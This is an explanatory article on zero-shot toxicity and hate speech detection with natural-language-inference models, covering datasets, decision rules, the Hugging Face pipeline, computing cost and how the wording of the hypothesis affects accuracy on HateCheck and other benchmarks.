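# Zero-shot toxicity classification with natural-language-inference models: how it works and how reliable it is

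## Toxic language, natural language inference and the models involved

Zero-shot toxicity classification is the detection of abusive text by a language model that has not been trained on texts labelled toxic or harmless. One method uses a model built for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one text follows from another. The user gives the model a comment and a sentence such as "This text contains hate speech", and treats the model's score for "follows" as a score for hate speech. *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (Yin, Hay and Roth, 2019) proposed the general method and tried it on topics, emotions and emergency needs such as water or shelter. *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection* (Goldzycher and Schneider, 2022) applied it to hate speech. The main reason the paper gives for using the method is that labelled examples are costly to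 produce and only a few languages have enough of them.

### Toxic, offensive and hateful text

"Toxic" is the umbrella term. Its best-known definition comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary whose free online service, Perspective API, scores comments for toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. "Nobody here wants to read your opinions" fits this definition, although it contains no swear words or insulting names.

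Offensive text insults somebody or uses profanity, as in "You make me sick." Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation, as in "You immigrants make me sick." *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses both sentences to test hate speech detectors and counts only the second as hateful, because the added word "immigrants" names a protected group.

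A good deal of hateful text contains no offensive language, although *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, treats hate speech as the worst kind of offensive language. In *THOS* (2023), a collection of tweets with separate labels for offence and hate, about 55% of the hateful tweets had no offensive language in them. *THOS* gives the example that teasing a friend about a sunburn is not hate speech, while a joke about other people's skin colour can be.

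These distinctions greatly affect how a classifier is scored. Davidson and colleagues published a widely used collection of 24,783 tweets in 2017. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports that crowdworkers sorted the tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither, and were told to judge the whole tweet in its likely context rather than react to particular words. According to *A Unified Deep Learning Architecture for Abuse Detection* (2018), they labelled 77% of the tweets offensive and 6% hateful. A researcher looking for hate speech therefore has about 6% of the tweets to find, while one looking for anything offensive or hateful has about 83%. A classifier that flagged every offensive tweet would do very well at the second task and very badly at the first.

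Other datasets define toxicity differently. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reserves "toxic" for vulgar or profane text, whether or not it abuses anyone. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) uses the word to cover hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) reviewed 135 datasets of hateful and abusive text and found that 23 gave no definition, 71 used an earlier one and 41 had their own. Even when a definition is published, it may not be the one annotators applied. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to make people leave, but Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that its annotators could call a comment toxic if it met only one of these conditions.

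There is some evidence that these differences affect measured accuracy. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) asked nine large language models (LLMs, generative models that classify by following a written instruction) to explain what makes content toxic, and compared each explanation with the definitions behind six datasets. Models whose explanation was closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a partial correlation of 0.41 after controlling for differences between the datasets. The correlation is moderate, but it suggests that some of what researchers count as error comes from different definitions of toxicity.

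### Natural language inference

In NLI the first text is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Suppose the premise is "The children are watering the school garden." Three hypotheses then get three different answers:

- "The school has a garden." The premise entails this.
- "The children enjoy gardening." The premise is neutral towards this, since it may or may not be so.
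- "The children are all asleep." The premise contradicts this.

Entailment in this sense is looser than entailment in logic. It covers whatever an ordinary reader would take to be definitely true given the premise, because of how researchers gathered the training data. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built the standard English collection, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI). They showed crowdworkers a sentence from an existing source and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The existing sentence became the premise and the new ones became its entailed, neutral and contradicted hypotheses, so the three classes were equal in size.

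MNLI has about 433,000 pairs, including 392,702 for training. For the 40,000 pairs set aside for development and testing, four more workers labelled each pair, and the majority of the five votes decided the official label. All five agreed on only 58% of these pairs. For example, one pair has the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." Its official label is neutral, but one of the four additional workers chose entailment, probably because lacto-vegetarians eat dairy.

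The premises come from ten kinds of American English, including government reports, fiction, travel guides, magazine articles and telephone conversations recorded in 1990 and 1991. The training portion includes only five of them. None of the ten is social media, the source of most text that people want to check for toxicity. An NLI model trained on MNLI alone therefore learns about insults, slang and misspellings mostly from its earlier, general training.

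For other languages, the usual resource is XNLI, the Cross-lingual Natural Language Inference corpus. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *XNLI*, collected 7,500 new English pairs by the MNLI procedure, 750 from each of the ten sources. Professional translators translated them into 14 more languages: Arabic, Bulgarian, Chinese, French, German, Greek, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Thai, Turkish, Urdu and Vietnamese. With the English originals, the corpus has 112,500 pairs. The translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately, and the researchers copied the labels from the English pairs.

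Copying a label is safe only if translation preserves the relation between the two sentences. To check this, Conneau and colleagues had two bilingual annotators relabel 100 pairs each in English and in French. The annotators recovered the original label for 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French ones, so translation into French, at least, seems to have changed the relation in few pairs. These hand-translated pairs were meant only for development and testing. The XNLI training data in the other 14 languages is a machine translation of the English training set (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019, *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*).

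### The NLI models

Three model families recur in work on zero-shot toxicity classification. All are transformers, neural networks that represent each word using the words around it, and all are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns the general patterns of a language from a large amount of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller labelled collection, in this case NLI pairs.

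RoBERTa-MNLI is based on RoBERTa, a network that Liu, Ott and colleagues (*RoBERTa*, 2019) pretrained to predict hidden words in over 160 gigabytes of English books, Wikipedia articles, news, stories and web pages. The version described in Microsoft Azure's *roberta-large-mnli* is the large RoBERTa network fine-tuned on MNLI.

BART-MNLI was pretrained on the same 160 gigabytes of text but with a different task. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, blanked out stretches of the text, shuffled its sentences, and trained the network to restore the original. Facebook distributes the version fine-tuned on MNLI and documents it in *bart-large-mnli*. Goldzycher and Schneider used this version to detect hate speech.

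XLM-RoBERTa-XNLI is the multilingual model. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues pretrained XLM-RoBERTa on more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages, again by having it predict hidden words. According to the model's documentation, *xlm-roberta-large-xnli*, its developer fine-tuned it on the MNLI training set together with the XNLI validation and test sets. The last round of training paired XNLI premises in one language with hypotheses in another, so that a user can test an English hypothesis against a Russian comment. Because the training data included XNLI's test set, XNLI is no longer a fair test of this model.

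Some variants are meant to handle social media text better, since MNLI's sources are more polite. morit, a developer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, built *XLM-T-ROBERTA-BASE-MNLI-XNLI* from a smaller XLM-RoBERTa with extra pretraining on Twitter posts in several languages, fine-tuning it on NLI data with hate speech detection in mind. Its accuracy on XNLI ranges from 85.1% in English to 70.5% in Urdu.

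The English models are good at inference itself. The best of the three systems that Williams and colleagues tried in 2017 got 72.2% of the MNLI test pairs right. Two years later, Lewis and colleagues reported 90.2% for RoBERTa and 89.9% for BART on the kinds of text that also occur in the training set. These percentages are for pairs like the one about the school garden, and high accuracy on such pairs does not guarantee high accuracy on insults.

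RoBERTa and BART improve on older systems partly because they process the premise and hypothesis together. The simpler systems of 2017 turned the premise into one list of numbers and the hypothesis into another, and compared the two lists only afterwards. For RoBERTa and BART, software joins the two texts into a single sequence, with special markers to show where each begins and ends. Every layer of the network can then relate any word of the hypothesis to any word of the premise. If the premise is a comment and the hypothesis mentions hate speech, the representation of "hate speech" already depends on the comment's content.

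The network computes three logits from the joined sequence, one each for contradiction, neutral and entailment. A logit is a raw score that can be negative and has no fixed upper limit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all three. For example, logits of −1.2 for contradiction, 0.4 for neutral and 2.1 for entailment become probabilities of about 3%, 15% and 82%. The model produces these three numbers for any pair of texts, and only the hypothesis relates them to toxicity.

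### Supervised toxicity classifiers

A supervised classifier, by contrast, takes in only one text, the comment, and its output has a fixed meaning learned from comments that people had labelled. A typical example is Detoxify, which is BERT, the transformer that RoBERTa improved on, fine-tuned on Jigsaw's Toxic Comment Classification dataset. That dataset contains 159,571 forum comments, of which 9.6% are toxic. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025), a study of messages on the social network Parler, gives sample scores on Detoxify's scale from 0 to 1. "Time to boycott Amazon" gets 0.10, "Catch them and throw them all in prison" gets 0.51, and a message calling a named person a liar and adding a cruder insult gets 0.84.

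The most influential supervised classifier has been Perspective API. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw retrained it from time to time without publishing version numbers, so scores from different years are not strictly comparable. The service will end on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to reproduce the Perspective scores that many of the published comparisons measure NLI models against.

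A supervised classifier learns from thousands of borderline comments where its annotators drew the line, but changing that definition requires new labels and new training. With an NLI model, changing the definition only requires rewriting one sentence. However, the NLI model has no record of how people labelled borderline cases, so it depends on what it learned about words like "hateful" from its general training and NLI pairs.

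### Measures of accuracy

Comparing the two requires some standard measures, defined here with an invented example. Suppose that 1,000 comments include 100 toxic ones, roughly the share in the Jigsaw dataset, and that a classifier labels them as follows.

| | Labelled toxic | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless comments | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

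Accuracy is the share of all comments that the classifier labels correctly (80 plus 810 out of 1,000, or 89%). Recall is the share of toxic comments that it labels toxic (80 out of 100, or 80%). Precision is the share of comments labelled toxic that are toxic (80 out of 170, or 47%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the classifier labels toxic (90 out of 900, or 10%). Even with a false positive rate of 10%, more than half of the flagged comments are harmless, because harmless comments outnumber toxic ones nine to one in this example.

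Accuracy can be very misleading when one class is much larger than the other. A program that labelled all 1,000 comments harmless would be right 90% of the time, more often than the classifier in the table, but would find no toxic comments. Many studies therefore report macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 is the harmonic mean of a class's precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. The classifier in the table has an F1 of 0.59 for the toxic class and 0.94 for the harmless class, which gives a macro F1 of 0.76. The program that labels everything harmless has a macro F1 of 0.47.

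All of these counts also depend on the threshold, the lowest score at which a comment gets the label "toxic". Raising the threshold lowers recall and the false positive rate or leaves them unchanged, and it usually raises precision.

### HateCheck

Overall measures of this kind do not show which sorts of text a classifier gets wrong. To test for this, Röttger and colleagues designed HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English test cases in 29 types, 18 of them hateful and 11 not. They chose the types after reviewing earlier studies and interviewing 21 employees of British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Most of the cases come from templates such as "I hate [IDENTITY]", which they filled with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

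The harmless types are more instructive because Röttger and colleagues made them resemble hateful ones as closely as possible. For example, "I love immigrants" differs from "I hate immigrants" by only one word. Other harmless cases contain profanity aimed at nobody, slurs that members of a group use for themselves, or counterspeech, which quotes or refers to hate speech to condemn it. A classifier that reacts to alarming words will misclassify many of these cases.

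Five annotators checked every case and agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement). The researchers then removed 173 cases so that no label was in doubt. Labels this clear are rare in this field, but getting them meant keeping the cases simple. They average about nine words, have no surrounding conversation, and leave out humour, because the people interviewed and the earlier literature did not agree on when a joke is hateful. HateCheck also tests only for hate speech, so a classifier that flags "You make me sick" is marked wrong even though the sentence is offensive.

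HateCheck's test set is also unbalanced. Of its 3,728 cases, 2,563 (68.8%) are hateful, a far higher share than in any ordinary stream of comments. Labeling every case hateful would therefore give 68.8% accuracy, with perfect recall, a false positive rate of 100% and a macro F1 of 0.41. A classifier with 75% accuracy on HateCheck is only about six points above this baseline, which ignores the text.

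## How an entailment score becomes a toxicity label

An ordinary classifier treats labels as numbers. If 1 stands for "toxic", training adjusts the network until it tends to output 1 for comments that annotators called toxic, without using the meaning of the word "toxic". Yin and colleagues pointed out that such a classifier cannot assign a label missing from its training data, whereas a person can ask whether the new label is true of the text. Their method gives an NLI model this question, phrased as a hypothesis about the text.

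### Turning labels into hypotheses

Yin and colleagues wrote an unfinished sentence for each kind of label they tested: "this text is about" for topics, "this text expresses" for emotions and "the people there need" for emergencies. They completed it with the label's name, as in "this text expresses anger", or with the label's definition from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English, which describes anger partly as "a feeling that is oriented toward some real or supposed grievance". When they used both hypotheses, they applied a label if the text entailed either one.

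Label names worked much better than definitions. A model fine-tuned on MNLI assigned 43.4% of posts from Yahoo's question-and-answer site to the correct topic out of ten when it used names, but only 17.2% when it used definitions. Names also did better for emotions and emergencies, though by less. The definitions may have done worse partly because they make clumsy sentences. Even so, the result is a little discouraging for toxicity detection, where a definition would be the natural way to specify what counts as hate speech.

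The researchers fine-tuned BERT separately on MNLI and two other NLI datasets. Before training, they relabelled every neutral pair as "not entailed", which left the model with two possible answers instead of three. This makes sense for classification because a comment that leaves open whether its writer is angry doesn't support the label "anger".

Yin and colleagues also proposed a stricter test of "zero-shot" classification, in which developers use no labelled examples for any of the labels. In most earlier work, researchers trained a classifier on some of the labels and tested it on all of them. On the stricter test, their MNLI model, using the topics' names and definitions together, chose the right topic for 37.9% of posts, compared with 10% for always choosing the same topic. When they trained it on labelled posts for five of the ten topics, it got 71% or 77% of the posts on those topics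 right, depending on which five they chose. The version of BERT they used was small by later standards, and Facebook notes in its documentation for BART-MNLI that the method works particularly well with larger models.

*BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) is stricter still and rules out using labelled examples even to tune settings or choose between models. This benchmark compares 38 models on 22 English datasets, four of which contain Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity or a form of it. By its standard, Goldzycher and Schneider's HateCheck results are not fully zero-shot, because they tried a range of hypotheses on HateCheck and kept the most accurate one. They acknowledged that this could make their system look better than it is, so they also tested it on ETHOS, a collection of YouTube and Reddit comments.

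### From a comment to three logits

Suppose the comment is "Nobody here wants to read your opinions" and the hypothesis is "This text is toxic." A program called a tokeniser splits both into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adds the markers. The network represents each token and marker as a vector, a long list of numbers, and recalculates the vectors in every layer.

The NLI models that Aarab trained then use only one vector from the last layer, the one for the opening marker. If *h* is that vector, two small final layers compute the logits as follows:

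logits = W₂ · LayerNorm(GELU(W₁*h* + b₁)) + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, all learned during NLI fine-tuning. The function GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard average and spread. Other NLI models arrange their final layers differently.

### Three decision rules

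At least three methods convert these logits into a label, and they can give opposite answers. In the formulas below, E, N and C are the logits for entailment, neutral and contradiction, and exp(x) is the constant *e* raised to the power x.

The drop-neutral rule ignores N and compares the other two logits:

score = exp(E) / (exp(E) + exp(C))

Facebook uses this rule in its sample code for BART-MNLI. Goldzycher and Schneider used it to detect hate speech, labelling a text hateful if its score was 0.5 or more. That threshold is equivalent to checking whether E is at least as large as C.

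The keep-neutral rule counts neutral against the label, together with contradiction:

score = exp(E) / (exp(E) + exp(N) + exp(C))

The keep-neutral rule follows the reasoning of Yin and colleagues, who merged neutral into "not entailed" before training. The rule does the merging after training, on a model that still has three outputs.

The rival-label rule requires a second hypothesis, such as "This text is not toxic." It ignores neutral and contradiction altogether and compares the entailment logit of the first hypothesis, E, with that of the second, R:

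score = exp(E) / (exp(E) + exp(R))

For every NLI model in the benchmark, Aarab chooses the label with the highest entailment logit. With two labels, this is the same as using a threshold of 0.5.

Suppose a comment paired with "This text is toxic" gets logits of 0.2 for entailment, 3.0 for neutral and −0.5 for contradiction. The same comment gets an entailment logit of 0.9 when paired with "This text is not toxic".

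| Rule | Calculation | Score | Label at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop neutral | 1.22 / (1.22 + 0.61) | 0.67 | Toxic |
| Keep neutral | 1.22 / (1.22 + 20.09 + 0.61) | 0.06 | Not toxic |
| Rival label | 1.22 / (1.22 + 2.46) | 0.33 | Not toxic |

All three rows use the same comment and model. A study that reports "the entailment score" of a text without giving the rule therefore omits information that can determine the result.

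### Texts that the model scores as neutral

In the example, a softmax over all three logits gives neutral a probability of about 92%, entailment 6% and contradiction 3%. The drop-neutral rule discards neutral and rescales the other two to sum to 100%, which gives entailment about two thirds. The rule therefore labels every text, even when the model assigns very little probability to either entailment or contradiction, and a small difference between the two can cause a comment to be labelled toxic.

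The keep-neutral score equals the drop-neutral score multiplied by one minus the probability of neutral (here 0.67 × 0.083, or 0.06). It is never higher than the drop-neutral score, so at any given threshold the keep-neutral rule flags only texts that the drop-neutral rule also flags. Its recall is therefore the same or lower, and its precision will usually be higher.

There is a little evidence that this happens in practice. In the forum thread *New pipeline for zero-shot text classification*, a user asked the developer of Hugging Face's zero-shot software why it ignores neutral. The user found that keeping neutral put too many texts in that class, but ignoring it sometimes made the model accept a label too easily. The developer ran a quick test on GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled with emotions, and found that keeping neutral lowered recall but raised precision and overall F1.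 The direction of the change fits the formula, although the developer gave no figures and the test covered emotions rather than toxicity.

Changing the threshold would not make the two rules equivalent, because they can also rank texts differently. Suppose a second invented comment has logits of 2.0 for entailment, 0 for neutral and 1.5 for contradiction. Its drop-neutral score is 0.62, slightly below the first comment's 0.67, but its keep-neutral score is 0.57, far above the first comment's 0.06. The model assigns substantial probability to both entailment and contradiction for the second comment but very little to either for the first, and dropping neutral hides this difference.

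In *zero-shot classification pipeline and manual pytorch versions are different results*, Hugging Face user james92 describes two programs that gave different scores for the text "one day I will see the world" and the label "Positive". BART-MNLI gave probabilities of 3.7% for entailment, 87.6% for neutral and 8.7% for contradiction, so the keep-neutral score is 0.04. Facebook's sample code, which drops neutral, gave 0.29. Hugging Face's software, which compared "Positive" with the rival labels "Neutral" and "Negative", gave 0.49 and ranked "Positive" first. The two programs were applying different rules, so the difference was not a mistake in the code, as james92 had wondered.

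High neutral scores may be common when the hypothesis is a label. MNLI hypotheses are about the situation the premise describes, such as children watering a garden. "This text is toxic" is about the premise as a piece of writing, and an NLI model has probably seen few such pairs. A comment about a late bus gives no reason to call it toxic, but nothing in it contradicts "toxic" the way "the children are all asleep" contradicts "the children are watering the garden".

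This might suggest that a model trained with only two answers, like those of Yin and colleagues, would do better. Aarab tested this by training three large networks both ways, with neutral merged into "not entailed" and with neutral as a separate class. For each network, the average macro F1 of the two versions differed by at most 0.01. However, Aarab applied the rival-label rule to both versions, so the test shows that merging neutral in training makes little difference when labels compete with each other. It doesn't show how merging affects a single hypothesis with a threshold.

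### Rival labels and the word "not"

The rival-label rule avoids the problem of neutral, but it makes the toxicity score depend on a second sentence. In the worked example, the rival was "This text is not toxic", with an entailment logit of 0.9. If the user had instead chosen "This text is polite" and its logit was −1.0, the score for "toxic" would be 0.77 rather than 0.33, for the same comment and first hypothesis. Many comments are neither toxic nor polite, and for these the rule compares two labels that both fit badly. Yin and colleagues dealt with this by allowing the answer "none" when the text entailed none of the hypotheses, an option that a plain comparison of two labels lacks.

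Using "not toxic" as the competing label covers every text that isn't toxic, but it makes the score depend on how well the model handles negation. If the word "not" has little effect on the logits, the two hypotheses get similar entailment logits, and every comment scores close to 0.5. Worse, the model may respond mainly to the word "toxic". An abusive comment could then raise both logits, and the difference between them would be largely accidental.

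The evidence on negation is mixed. An example in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* uses BART-MNLI to classify a message about an iPhone problem that needs fixing "asap". "Urgent" scores 0.504 and "not urgent" only 0.003, so "not" clearly had an effect, though this is a single example chosen to illustrate the software. Goldzycher and Schneider found that the same model did badly when the negation was in the comment itself. With the hypothesis "That contains hate speech", it correctly cleared only 33.1% of the HateCheck cases that negate a hateful statement. This result concerns negation in the premise, not the hypothesis, but it is a good reason to test a negated label before relying on it.

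### The Hugging Face pipeline

Many users never choose a decision rule, because Hugging Face's zero-shot classification pipeline has one built in. The pipeline takes a text and a list of candidate labels, turns each label into a hypothesis, runs an NLI model and returns a score for each label. The usual model is BART-MNLI, which had 2.95 million downloads in a single month, according to Facebook's page for it. By default, the pipeline puts each label into the template "This example is …", so "toxic" becomes "This example is toxic". Hugging Face recommends experimenting with other templates, and the wording can matter a good deal.

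The "multi_label" setting determines which rule the pipeline uses. It is off by default, so the pipeline assumes that exactly one label is correct and applies the rival-label rule to the whole list, which makes the scores add up to 1. With the setting on, several labels can be correct at once, so the pipeline scores each label separately by the drop-neutral rule, and the scores need not add up to 1. In the forum thread, the developer considered adding an option to keep neutral, but Hugging Face's documentation does not list one.

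When the list contains only one label, the software applies the drop-neutral rule whatever the setting, because a label compared with no others would always score 1. With the logits in the worked example, a user who supplies only the label "toxic" gets a score of 0.67. If the user then adds "not toxic", the pipeline changes rules without warning and the score for "toxic" falls to 0.33.

The two settings can also agree. Facebook's example classifies "one day I will see the world" with the labels "travel", "cooking" and "dancing". "Travel" scores 0.99 when the labels compete, and scores the same with "multi_label" on and "exploration" added to the list, where "exploration" gets 0.94. The choice of setting matters much less when the model scores entailment much higher than contradiction for the right label and much lower for the wrong ones.

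With the default setting, a second true label can lower a label's score. In the iPhone example, "urgent" gets only 0.504 because "phone", which is equally correct, gets 0.479. If "urgent" and "not urgent" had been the only labels, "urgent" would have scored about 0.99. Overlapping toxicity categories can have the same problem. A message that is both an insult and a threat might get 0.5 for each, and if a third label also fit, all three could fall below 0.5.

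It therefore makes more sense to turn "multi_label" on for overlapping categories, but many labels may then get high scores. When a user in *New pipeline for zero-shot text classification* reported many scores above 0.9, the developer replied that this sometimes happens and recommended the default setting wherever possible. The developer said that picking the best of several labels is much easier than judging from a label's name alone whether it applies, and advised users who need independent scores to try out examples and see which threshold works best.

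### Computing cost

The network processes the comment and the hypothesis together, so it needs a separate forward pass (one run from input to logits) for each combination of the two. Checking a million comments against one hypothesis takes a million passes. Adding "not toxic" as a competing hypothesis raises that to two million, and using one hypothesis for each of Jigsaw's six categories (toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate) takes six million. A supervised classifier can score all six categories in one pass per comment.

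Zaratiana, Pasternak and colleagues (2025), in *GLiNER2*, measured how long this takes on an ordinary processor, without the graphics chips that usually run large networks. Their NLI model was based on DeBERTa, a more recent relative of BERT, and had 435 million parameters, about as many as BART-MNLI. The table gives the time in milliseconds to classify one text. The classifiers GLiClass and GLiNER2 process all the labels in a single pass.

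| Number of labels | NLI model | GLiClass | GLiNER2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,714 | 137 | 130 |
| 10 | 3,404 | 131 | 132 |
| 20 | 6,758 | 140 | 163 |
| 50 | 16,897 | 190 | 208 |

The NLI model takes about 340 milliseconds per label, however many labels there are. At that speed, one processor would need almost four days to check a million comments against one hypothesis and more than three weeks for six. Zaratiana and colleagues developed GLiNER2, and both faster models are less than half the size of the NLI model, so not all of the difference comes from the number of passes. The gap would also be much smaller for a single toxicity hypothesis than for 50 labels, and it starts to matter when a user combines several hypotheses.

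The extra passes let an NLI model compare the text with each label word by word. *SCX Router* (2026), which describes a system for choosing between language models, contrasts NLI-style models with embedding models, which turn each text and each label into a vector separately, much as the simpler NLI systems of 2017 did. An embedding model can calculate the label vectors once and reuse them for every text, which saves computation but loses most of the word-by-word comparison. GLiClass is a compromise that puts the text and all the labels into the same sequence, so they can still interact but need only one pass.

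For users who want to keep an NLI model but save time, the developer suggested in the forum thread using a fast, simple classifier to rule out unlikely labels, or switching to a distilled model, a smaller network trained to imitate a larger one. On a four-topic news dataset, the smallest distilled version of BART-MNLI got 72.5% right, compared with 68.9% for the full model. The developer called the dataset easy and the results far from conclusive. The results do not show that a smaller model would do as well on veiled insults.

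### Long texts

A network can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. For BART-MNLI the limit is 1,024 (roughly 750 English words), according to the configuration file quoted in james92's thread, and the hypothesis and markers use up a few of them. When a text is too long, the pipeline cuts off the end of the premise and leaves the hypothesis whole, because the network needs the hypothesis to test the comment against. Anything after the cut has no effect on the score, even a slur at the end of a thousand harmless words.

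This seldom matters for short comments. HateCheck's cases are far below the limit, and the Wikipedia comments in Aarab's toxicity datasets average between 86 and 99 tokens. It matters more for blog posts, transcripts and whole discussion threads. Because the usual test sets contain short texts, we can learn very little from them about how the method performs on long documents.

The developer of the pipeline knew of no ideal solution and suggested splitting a long text into segments and combining their scores. Averaging the scores can hide a single abusive passage. If one segment out of ten scores 0.95 and the others score 0.05, the average is 0.14. Taking the highest score would catch that passage but increase false positives. If each harmless segment has an independent 5% chance of being flagged, about 40% of harmless ten-segment documents would be flagged. Splitting can also separate a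 hateful quotation from the sentence that condemns it. Each segment also needs its own forward pass for every hypothesis.

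## How the wording of the hypothesis changes the result

Every decision rule needs a hypothesis, and an NLI model can score two wordings of it very differently even when most readers would treat them as the same claim, as with "This example is hate speech" and "That contains hate speech." In published tests, such a change in wording has shifted accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

### Near-synonyms on HateCheck

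Goldzycher and Schneider tested 28 wordings of the hypothesis with BART-MNLI on all of HateCheck. Four were fragments such as "Hateful." The rest were short sentences built from a subject ("it", "this" or "that", with or without "text" or "example"), a verb ("is" or "contains") and a label ("hate speech", "hateful" or "hateful content"). The table gives the accuracy in percent for three of the endings. A dash marks a combination the paper does not list.

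| Subject | "… contains hate speech" | "… is hate speech" | "… is hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| That | 79.4 | – | 66.6 |
| This | 79.1 | – | 70.6 |
| It | 78.7 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| This text | 78.8 | 69.5 | 78.7 |
| That text | 78.8 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| This example | 77.3 | 67.2 | 77.4 |
| That example | – | 66.6 | 76.8 |

Accuracy on the 3,728 cases is 79.4% with the best wording, "That contains hate speech", and 66.6% with "That example is hate speech", a difference of about 477 cases. The second wording is less accurate than calling every case hateful, which gets 68.8% right. The average over all the wordings is 75.1%.

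Goldzycher and Schneider report an average of 78.2% for wordings with "contain" and 73.9% for those with "is", but the twelve "is" sentences they list average 72.1%. The verb matters less than these averages suggest, since "This text is hateful" does as well as "This text contains hate speech". The low scores come from wordings with "is hate speech", which average 68.7%, and from "is hateful" after a bare "this" or "that". Perhaps "That is hateful" does worse because "that" can refer to what the comment describes as well as to the comment itself, but they did not test this.

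The Hugging Face pipeline's default template is "This example is …", so a user who enters the single label "hate speech" is using a hypothesis that scored 67.2% in these results. Entering "hateful" instead gives a hypothesis that scored 77.4%.

We cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a poor wording flags too many texts or too few. A wording might also rank the texts well but give them all higher scores, in which case a threshold above the fixed 0.5 would recover some of the lost accuracy.

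Goldzycher and Schneider also tried different wordings for narrower questions, whose answers they used to correct the main hypothesis's result. One question was whether a comment supports a hateful statement that it quotes. They replaced the quotation with "[X]" and used only HateCheck cases that condemn what they quote, so the right answer was always no. "This text supports [X]" gave the right answer 100% of the time, "This text is for [X]" 69.4% and "That example is for [X]" 0%. The last two may have failed partly because "is for" can also mean "is intended for". A model that rejected the hypothesis for every text would also get 100%, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the first wording works.

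The wording also affected how well the model detected a text's topic. The hypothesis "This text is about religion" detected 83.9% of the cases that mention Muslims, while "That is about religion" detected only 21.1%. Accuracy differed much less (97.5% and 89.6%) because only about 13% of the cases mention Muslims.

### Other models and datasets

Yuzbashyan, Banar and colleagues (2023), in *An Exploration of Zero-Shot Natural Language Inference-Based Hate Speech Detection*, looked at whether a good wording stays good when the model or the dataset changes. They wrote 111 hypotheses by hand and tested them on three models:

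- BART-MNLI
- XLM-RoBERTa-large-XNLI-ANLI, a version of XLM-RoBERTa whose training added ANLI, a collection of deliberately difficult NLI pairs
- Flan-T5-large, a generative model trained to follow written instructions, including NLI tasks

Their four datasets were HateCheck, FRENK (Facebook comments about LGBT people and migrants), OLID (tweets labelled offensive or not) and the Contextual Abuse Dataset, or CAD (Reddit posts that annotators read together with the preceding conversation). They called all the abuse in these datasets "hate speech". Like Goldzycher and Schneider, they dropped the neutral label and set the threshold at 0.5.

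They illustrated the effect of paraphrasing with Flan-T5 on FRENK. The scores are macro F1 multiplied by 100.

| Label | "This text is …" | "It is …" | "This text contains … content" | "It contains … content" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hateful | – | – | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| racist | 67.9 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 63.1 |
| xenophobic | 55.8 | – | 66.8 | 53.0 |

Replacing "This text" with "It" lowers the score for "contains xenophobic content" by 13.8 points but slightly raises it for "is racist". "This text contains" scores 11 points higher than "This text is" for "xenophobic" but lower for "racist", so a rule such as "always use *contains*" would fail on this small table. The researchers picked these examples to show how much scores can vary, so 13.8 points is probably not a typical change.

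To study the pattern across all 111 hypotheses, they listed the F1 scores for each of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, with the hypotheses in the same order, and calculated the correlation between every two lists. A correlation near 1 means that wordings that do well in one setting also do well in the other, and a correlation of 0 means that success in one does not help predict success in the other.

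Yuzbashyan and colleagues published correlations that average 0.59 for the same model on two datasets, but only 0.22 for two models on the same dataset. They concluded that users can reuse a good hypothesis on a new dataset if they keep the same model, but should look for another hypothesis if they change models.

This advice is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the results for Flan-T5, whose average correlation between datasets is 0.83, compared with 0.49 for BART and 0.45 for XLM-RoBERTa. Between HateCheck and CAD, the correlation is only 0.10 for BART and −0.16 for XLM-RoBERTa, so knowing the best wording on HateCheck is of little help to a BART user choosing one for Reddit posts. This may be because 68.8% of HateCheck is hateful but only 16.9% of CAD is, so a hypothesis that leads the model to flag nearly everything does much less harm on HateCheck than on CAD.

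The researchers then repeated the analysis with only the hypotheses that name a type or target of hate, such as "This text is homophobic". The average correlations were about the same as before, at 0.61 for the same model and 0.26 for the same dataset. The researchers had expected each dataset to favour the labels that matched its content, which would have removed the correlation between datasets.

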